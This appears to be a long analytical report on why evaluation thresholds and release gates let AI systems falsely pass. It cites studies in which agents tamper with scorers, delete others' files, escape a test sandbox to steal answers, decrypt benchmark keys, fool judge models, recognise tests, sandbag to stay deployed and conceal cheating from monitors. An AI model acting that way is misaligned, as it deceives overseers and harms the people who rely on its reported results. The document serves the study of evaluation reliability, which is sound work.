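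Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. In their version, an agent's work has N separate qualities, of which the evaluation covers only K, and the agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among them. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real priorities. If a quality is worth w to the developer and the evaluation rewards it at a rate r, its weight in the agent's decisions is

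- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't

Suppose accuracy and clear warnings about risk are equally valuable, so w is 1 for both, but the evaluation rewards only accuracy, so r is 1 for accuracy and 0 for warnings. If λ is 0.5, accuracy gets a weight of 1 and warnings get 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into accuracy and 20% into warnings. The total value is about 5% lower than with an even split.

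Wang and Huang prove that a loss of this kind occurs in their model whenever the evaluation leaves out any quality. The proof assumes that the agent responds to the evaluation, that its effort is limited, and that extra effort on any one quality brings diminishing returns. The neglected qualities then get less effort than they would under the developer's own priorities.

Wang and Huang's second proof concerns agents that use software tools. Pairs of tools can interact in ways that need separate checks, and 5 tools form 10 pairs while 50 form 1,225. They assume that a constant share of these pairs matters. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers eventually falls towards zero.

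Their conclusion that gaming then grows worse without bound doesn't follow from their earlier result, which shows that incomplete coverage causes some loss but not that the loss keeps growing as coverage shrinks. In the square-root example, extended to many equally valuable qualities, the loss peaks at about 6% when the evaluation covers a third of them. As coverage falls further, the loss shrinks towards zero, because the few rewarded qualities can draw only a little effort away from the others. The result could differ if the evaluation attached larger rewards to the few qualities it still covered.

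Wang and Huang also conjecture that, beyond some level of ability, an agent will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that a more capable agent could then be worse for its developer than a less capable one. They give a partial argument for a crossover point but haven't verified a condition that a full proof would need. Their basic result doesn't depend on either conjecture.

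In both multitask models, every extra point of score brings some extra reward. Under a fixed threshold, the incentive to neglect unmeasured work is strongest just below the line and almost disappears well above it. A team comfortably past the accuracy threshold can spend a month on risk warnings without endangering its release, while a team paid a bonus for every point of accuracy would earn less by doing so. Thresholds therefore distort work most when they are hard to reach, and an easy one may leave teams freer to work on unmeasured qualities than a continuous reward would.

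### When a threshold works as intended

Under the same theory, a threshold can work well in some conditions. Holmström discusses a result by the economist James Mirrlees for a worker who controls only how hard to work, and whose output also depends on luck. Fixed pay above a cut-off, with a severe penalty below it, can come arbitrarily close to the ideal contract. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and the scheme performs poorly once the worker can adjust as results come in. Still, it shows that a cut-off is not a bad incentive in itself, and the problems arise when there are ways to reach it other than working harder.

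Some metrics are hard to pass without improving the property because they measure it directly. Maiorano's 15-second limit on response time is an example. The users cared about the wait itself, so a build that answers within 15 seconds in normal use gives them what they wanted. Developers could still meet the limit by making answers shorter and less helpful, because it directly measures only speed. Wang and Huang accept that their result fails when an evaluation covers every quality that matters. They think such coverage is technically possible in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, but unrealistic for general AI.

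A less direct metric can also work if real improvement is the easiest way to raise it. If the judge compares every fee in a draft with the current price list, a confident tone won't help, and the easiest way to pass is to look up the fee. The contractors in Texarkana could raise scores more easily by teaching the test answers than by teaching better. A metric that works can also stop working when someone discovers a shortcut that is easier than real improvement.

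Evidence from schools shows that pressure to meet a threshold can bring lasting benefits or do harm. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, examines Texas high schools in the 1990s, which the state rated partly on exam results. Schools at risk of the lowest rating, Low Performing, raised their pupils' exam scores. Those pupils were later more likely to have completed a four-year degree and earned more at age 25, gains that teaching to the test alone would be unlikely to produce. Pressure to reach a higher rating had no overall effect, but the lowest-scoring pupils in schools under that pressure ended up with much less education and lower earnings.

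## How much do repeated attempts and selection raise the chance of passing?

An assistant with a true pass rate of 90% has about a 14% chance of scoring 95% on 60 tests. If the bank lets the team try again after a failure, each attempt adds another chance. With k independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.137)^k

This comes to 52% for five attempts and 77% for ten, without any change to the assistant.

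Retries help good assistants less than weak ones, because good assistants usually pass on the first attempt. An assistant with a true rate of 97% does so 89% of the time. If half the candidates are weak, they make up 13% of those that pass when each candidate gets one attempt, and 34% when each gets five.

A stricter rule reduces the effect of repeated attempts. If the bank allows no failures in 60 tests, the 90% assistant has only a 2% chance of passing in ten attempts. But an assistant with a true success rate just under 95%, which the rule should pass only 5% of the time on a single attempt, has a 38% chance. To keep that chance at 5% over ten attempts, the bank would have to require just over 100 tests without a failure in each attempt.

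These figures assume that every attempt uses 60 newly drawn tests. If the bank reuses the same 60 and the assistant always gives the same answers, further attempts give the same score. Most models' answers vary, so the benefit of repeated attempts usually falls between these two cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. On one test set, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The actual figure is 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

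Passing can also become easier when a team uses the results of one attempt to prepare for the next. A team that knows which six questions its assistant failed can fix its answers to three of them and score 57 out of 60 next time, although the assistant's true pass rate has hardly changed.

When a model passes by scoring below a capability threshold, repeating the whole evaluation gives the developer more chances to get a low score, but letting the model retry each task raises the score.

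### Resampling until the judge accepts

An output gate can allow repeated attempts at a single question. If the judge rejects a draft, the assistant writes another, and the customer sees the first draft that the judge accepts.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones. On an easy question, where half the drafts are good, it accepts 450 good drafts and 25 bad ones out of every 1,000, so about 95% of accepted drafts are good. On a hard question, where only 2% are good, it accepts 18 good drafts and 49 bad ones, so only about 27% of accepted drafts are good. An accepted draft is therefore least likely to be good on the questions where the assistant writes the fewest good drafts.

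Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance that the customer sees a good answer within N attempts:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The chance that a draft is good and the judge accepts it is a, and the chance that the judge accepts it, whether or not it is good, is s. The first factor is the share of accepted drafts that are good, which retrying can't change. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one draft, which rises towards 1 with more attempts.

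With one attempt at the hard question, the customer gets an apology 93% of the time. With ten attempts, the customer sees an answer half the time, and 73% of those answers are wrong. If the bank receives equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the overall results are:

| Attempts allowed | Easy questions answered | Hard questions answered | Wrong share of all answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 7% | 14% |
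| 3 | 86% | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 50% | 28% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 39% |

The share of wrong answers rises with more attempts because few easy questions remain after the first few. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the bank does best with two attempts. With five or more, showing no answers would be better.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in programming. Models retried short coding tasks until a program passed the tasks' original tests, and the researchers then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. At the same four-to-one ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing were free. Among programs that passed the original tests, the faulty share rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B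 but only gradually for the Code Llama models. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether solutions accepted after more attempts are more often wrong. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and an automatic check accepted those whose final answer matched the key. Three mathematicians graded 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, which were defined by how many attempts the model needed for its first acceptance. The graders didn't know which group a solution came from. They judged 28% of solutions wrong when the model had needed one or two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The wrong solutions included some that reached the right answer through broken reasoning. With 100 solutions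 per group, the gap between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is too large for that.

Real judges can also be much worse than the one in the bank example. Iyengar analysed eight judge models on competition mathematics problems and found that they accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, only 65% of accepted answers would be right even if half the drafts were right. Adding judges barely helped, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On a set of science questions, however, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of questions that ended with a right answer by up to 4.8 percentage points. The answers came from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, so current judges and models may give different figures.

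One advantage of retrying is that false fails do less harm. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes olympiad proofs and accepts one only if all 16 judgements by two trained checkers approve it. If the checkers reject a good proof, the system keeps it as a candidate for refinement. In an audit of 300 proofs, the strict rule accepted about 1% of the incorrect ones. Requiring only 14 approvals raised this to 17% and added one incorrect proof for each correct one gained. If the bank's judge accepted 1% of bad drafts instead of 5%, 65% of the accepted answers to the hard question would be good, but if it accepted 17%, only 10% would be.

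### Picking the best version

Teams test several prompts, settings or checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) and keep the one that scores best. They rarely submit the same version repeatedly.

Suppose the bank's team has ten versions, all with a true accuracy of 88%, and the release gate requires 90% on 500 questions. Each version has about a 9% chance of passing. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 60%, and the best score averages slightly above 90%. Similar versions tend to fail the same questions, so the real chance that at least one passes is probably lower. On 500 new questions, the top-scoring version would again have about a 9% chance of passing.

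Testing several versions is worthwhile if some really are better than others, because the one with the highest score will tend to be a better one. Its score will still tend to be too high, as will the scores of drafts that pass an output gate.

### What a reused test set gives away

The calculation for ten versions assumes that the team prepared all of them before seeing any scores. In practice, the team uses each score to decide what to try next, so information about the test questions gradually leaks into the assistant. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that tuning a model's settings on a held-out test leaks information this way, as does using the test to decide when to stop training.

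In one experiment, researchers generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No method can predict such labels with a true accuracy above 50%. The researchers kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples because the researchers had already used those examples to choose the attributes.

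A team can extract information about hidden test labels from scores alone. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions in which entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 4,000 hidden labels, 500 random submissions would produce a final score of about 58%, but the attacker's predictions on any other data would still be no better than chance. The error in the reported score grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels.

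A gate that reports only pass or fail reveals much less. Until the first pass, the team learns only that each version failed, so it could have planned every version in advance. Its chance of a false pass in five attempts is therefore at most five times the chance in one, even if all five use the same questions. Under the rule that allows no failures in 60 tests, that is at most about 1% for the assistant with a true rate of 90%. This argument does not apply if the team learns its score or which questions it got wrong.

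Dwork and colleagues extend this reasoning in SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about a held-out set but stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. Allowing more "yes" answers increases the number of possible histories of answers and weakens the method's guarantee.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions that publish scores. It uses error rates, so lower scores are better. The organiser first chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.

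1. The Ladder starts with no best score.
2. When a submission arrives, it calculates the error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If this beats the best published rate by more than the step, it publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, it publishes the old best rate again.

An entrant who makes a tiny improvement therefore learns only that the improvement was tiny. If the step is one percentage point, the published rate can improve only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions arrive. Most of the random guesses in the attack produce no new information.

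Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score is with high probability close to the true best score so far. The error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions, k, than √(k/n). The guarantee covers only the best result, and entrants get no accurate score for their other submissions.

For a small release gate that takes ten submissions on 500 questions, the margin of error the proof guarantees is more than 35 percentage points. This is the worst case, and the Ladder did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own step by testing whether each improvement is statistically significant, though they call that test mainly heuristic. This version showed only a small bias under the attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the competition platform Kaggle, it produced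 almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

Entrants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each one gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, lets a team ask many questions about a held-out set. The team has full access to its training data but can query the held-out data only through Thresholdout. The operator sets a tolerance, a noise level and a budget.

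1. The team asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a new version.
2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two figures differ by less than the tolerance, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the training figure. The team learns only that the figures are close.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and takes one unit from the budget.
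5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program thus reveals details of the held-out data only when the team has overfitted, meaning its version does better on the training data than on new data. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough held-out data, every answer is close to the true value with high probability until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

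When the noise experiment was repeated with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted to the held-out data. The tolerance was 0.04, which is smaller than the proof requires, and the reported accuracy could be off by four percentage points. At a 90% release gate, an error that large could easily change the decision, so the bank would still want a fresh test before release.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

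The best-documented case of developers selecting among private versions of a model is from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The leaderboard has no fixed threshold, but a developer that wants first place has to beat the current leader's score.

Chatbot Arena let developers test variants privately and publish only the best one's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants there in March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for vision models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena.

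To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point difference. Picking the best of several scores can inflate the result because it favors scores that are high by chance. If 27 identical copies had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but that gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

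The paper also simulated the gain from private testing, but its figures conflict. A summary box gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the simulated numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. Arena also denied that its policy was undisclosed, saying it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any developer could test several variants if there was capacity.

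The paper's figure of a gain of up to 112% comes from an experiment in training on Arena data, not from private testing. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons and the 70% version won 49.9%, a relative increase of 112%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

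Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts scored by a judge model doesn't represent its live leaderboard, where people vote. That fairly limits how far the 112% figure applies, but the experiment still shows how a model can improve on one kind of test without improving more generally. Private testing also makes such training easier, because every variant on the leaderboard collects more prompts from users. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

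Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a developer could test. Arena replied that it planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes remove the luck from the winner's score because they play no part in choosing the winner. The bank could likewise test its chosen version on new questions, but it would have to do so before release, since customers start relying on the assistant's answers straight away.

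## What have AI systems been found doing to pass fixed checks?

Retries and selection can raise a score even if the system does nothing unusual. Researchers have also seen AI systems write answers that judges overrate, satisfy a checker without doing the task, and act differently when they recognise a test. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and experiments in which no release depended on the score. It shows that false passes are possible, but not how often they happen when a release does depend on the score. Developers do rely on such scores, though. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists deployment readiness among the decisions that the company's safety evaluations inform.

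### Answers that judges overrate

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model, and the system's score is how often it wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the reference model to be concise or verbose. It won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when concise and 64.3% when verbose. Some longer answers are more useful, so not all of the difference is error. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

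In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that returned the same text for every question, which they had designed to confuse the judge. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, even with the length correction. The text didn't answer any of the questions, so practically every win was a mistake by the judge. AlpacaEval ranks systems and has no pass mark, but an output gate that used the same comparison would have shown users this text most of the time.

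A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training, without a human attacker. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a judge compared a model's answers with known solutions. The model drifted towards replies with only a stock opening line and no solution, because the judge often accepted them. Several widely used models made the same mistake when acting as judges. After noticing the weakness, the researchers trained a judge on examples of these empty replies, and it rejected nearly all of them.

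More recent judges still make errors in a candidate's favour, as GPT-5.4 did with the university policy assistant. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also cites evidence that judges tend to favour their own model's writing, which is called self-preference. A bank that used the same model to write and score answers would have to check for this.

Judge models did better in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave agents programming problems with easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A judge model was highly effective at recognising unambiguous cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Judges may be more reliable when they look for a specific act than when they grade overall quality.

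### Proxy reward and true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect judge for a long time. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human preferences and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model to score well on these. The smaller models' score, the proxy reward, kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

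They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model with d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold reward followed

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

and when they used reinforcement learning, it followed

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and the original language model has a gold reward of zero. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Picking the best of 1,000 answers instead of the best of 10 roughly doubles the distance, from about 1.2 to about 2.4.

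Versions from before and after the peak can have the same gold reward, but the later one has a higher proxy reward. A release gate based on the proxy could therefore reject the earlier version and pass the later one. The experiment used models that are small by current standards, and it used a model in place of people. It is good evidence that gold reward rises and then falls, but the exact formulas may not fit current systems.

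### Agents that satisfy the checker

Agents have more ways to pass a test than chatbots do, because they can edit files, run programs and sometimes reach the scoring code. NIST describes a problem called reward hacking, in which models trained with reinforcement learning can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

One of the latest measurements of cheating is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100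 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models, which anyone can download | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
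| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best of the newest models seldom cheat on these tasks. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 models range from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the models aren't directly comparable because Flash is Google's cheaper line.

These percentages are not rates of false passes, because an agent that crosses a boundary might still do its task properly, and one that tampers with a scorer might still fail. The agent that deleted the other team's file, however, would falsely pass a check that measured only free disk space. The estimates are also imprecise, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If a developer required a rate below 5%, Opus 5.5 would pass, but its true rate could well be above 5%.

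Measured cheating rates also depend on the choice of tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same rate. Some of the runs that the grader marked as cheating initially looked like grader errors, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from those in the descriptions.

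The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every model it checked. In its tests, a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, within set rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports cheating rates for five models, with 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models searched the web for answers, got around the limits of the test environment or probed the software that ran the test. When the testers asked afterwards, the models acknowledged the cheating as wrong less than half the time. If the runs are independent, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

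METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating when it measured the model's ability to complete software tasks before release (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up, and the final measurement depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

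It is unclear whether testers should count a cheat as a success or a failure. Counting it as a success may overstate the model's ability, so the model could wrongly fail a check that requires its ability to stay below a threshold. Counting it as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, so the model could wrongly pass. METR's evaluation shows that a score can be unreliable when a developer is deciding about a release, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed a check.

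*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to studying a fixed check. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Some agents were given an explicit rule that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see teammates' submissions, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

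Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents that saw it from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The behaviour carried over to a new task with no earlier submissions to see, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid built these gates for the experiments, so the results show how readily agents produce false passes under such a rule, but not how often companies' gates let them through.

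*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found less cheating. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the variation across these studies may come from the tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and argues that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start.

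Users have reported similar behaviour in ordinary work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model classified 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. In some of these cases, agents may have falsely passed checks that people actually used, such as a company's software tests, but nobody has verified the reports. The reports also don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

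In the most serious known case, described by Hochberg (2026) in *Fixed or just hidden?*, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they looked for test solutions and details of the scorer. OpenAI was testing several models in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model exploits software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. About 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI was measuring the models' full abilities, so stolen answers would have inflated the score. Under a capability threshold, an inflated score would lead to a false fail, though the break-in was itself strong evidence of hacking ability.

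### Systems that recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars did falsely pass a test required for sale. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show in a laboratory test that the car's emissions stay within fixed limits. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it was running. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured two of the models on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other mostly 5 to 20 times. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

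Unlike Volkswagen's software, an AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web, and its publishers encrypt the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one and decrypted the answers. According to the news site The Decoder, the model found the key in public code and decrypted all 1,266.

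The effect on the overall score was tiny. Anthropic later flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version, including answers leaked on the web. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered it to about 85.9%. Individual answers were wrongly counted as successful searches, but BrowseComp has no pass mark, and a score correction this small would change only a very close decision.

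Anthropic also measures evaluation awareness inside its models. In its automated audits, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal state, then a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

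As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% therefore doesn't mean that the model behaved better than usual in 43% of its audits. The figure also depends on a judge model and a fixed cut-off, so it shares the weaknesses of other such scores. It makes a false pass in a safety audit more plausible, but doesn't show that one occurred.

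Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give a better idea of how that awareness affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports such work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when awareness of the test was removed and rarer when it was added, so a model that recognises a safety test would look safer than it is. Awareness was also rising, from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning.

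Apollo later tested Muse Spark, a model from Meta. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model mentioned more often than any other Apollo had seen that it was being tested, and it named Apollo and METR in its reasoning. In some test scenarios it deliberately underperformed so that it would stay in use. Underperforming could let a model wrongly pass a test that requires it to score below a capability threshold, although these scenarios were staged.

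OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how safely agents respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. A fixed threshold on such an evaluation could therefore reject a model that behaves well enough with real users.

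The gap may have arisen because the models misunderstood what the test was checking. It was largest in models that most often stated the wrong objective in their reasoning. When Hsu and Arnesen told agents only that they were being evaluated, performance didn't change significantly. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted performance substantially, in opposite directions. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultancy's commentary on the experiment, puts the swing for GPT-6.1 Sol at 74 percentage points. With a swing that large, a developer could move the same model from a fail to a pass by rewording the prompt.

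An experiment on an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, supports this explanation. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compares cases where the model reasons that a request is testing its ability to follow instructions with cases where it reasons that the request is testing its limits. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A single score for evaluation awareness would not distinguish between the two.

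The same explanation may account for a result with Claude Fable 5.2. peralice added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the line reveals roughly what the test measures as well as that there is a test, it is closer to OpenAI naming the objective than to OpenAI saying only that an evaluation was under way. The result comes from a single artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative in the post.

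Evaluation awareness still affects how to read the low cheating rates in the newest models. If Fable 5.2 cheats less when it detects that a benchmark measures behaviour, its 4.1% rate on Gray Swan's test could understate how often it cheats in ordinary work. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of all, but it also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's safety report (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The improvement may still be real. OpenAI's agents behaved better in real use than in evaluations, so awareness could even make some scores overstate misbehaviour.

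*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested. Even capable models stopped mentioning it when they were no longer instructed to reflect on their situation. However, a model can recognize a test and behave differently without mentioning it, so silence is weak evidence that a test result will hold in real use.

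### When a penalty hides cheating

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, argues that penalising cheating in training can favour cheating that the developer's monitor doesn't catch, much as a pesticide favours resistant insects.

His mathematical model gives an agent a reward of 1 for passing a task. Honest work costs the agent some effort, cheating has a cost k, and concealing the cheating costs a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K. If the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches a cheat, the average payoffs are

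- open cheating: 1 − d_O − k
- concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

The agent therefore does better by hiding its cheating than by cheating openly whenever d_O − d_K, the drop in its chance of losing the reward, is greater than c, the cost of hiding.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of concealed cheating, k and c are both 0.05, and doing honest work reduces the agent's net reward by 0.3. Before the penalty is introduced, open cheating yields 0.95 and honest work yields 0.70, so the agent learns to cheat on every task. With the penalty, open cheating yields only 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.50. Honest work still yields 0.70 on tasks the agent can solve, which is more than either kind of cheating. On impossible tasks, honest work yields nothing, so concealed cheating yields the most.

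If one task in ten is impossible and the agent can tell which, the penalty cuts cheating from every run to 10% of runs. But the monitor flags only 4% of runs, so a release gate that allows 5% would pass an agent that cheats on twice that share. For the penalty alone to eliminate the remaining cheating, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed attempts. An agent that isn't sure which tasks it can solve may also cheat on solvable ones, because with these numbers it does better by cheating covertly whenever it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that the task is impossible.

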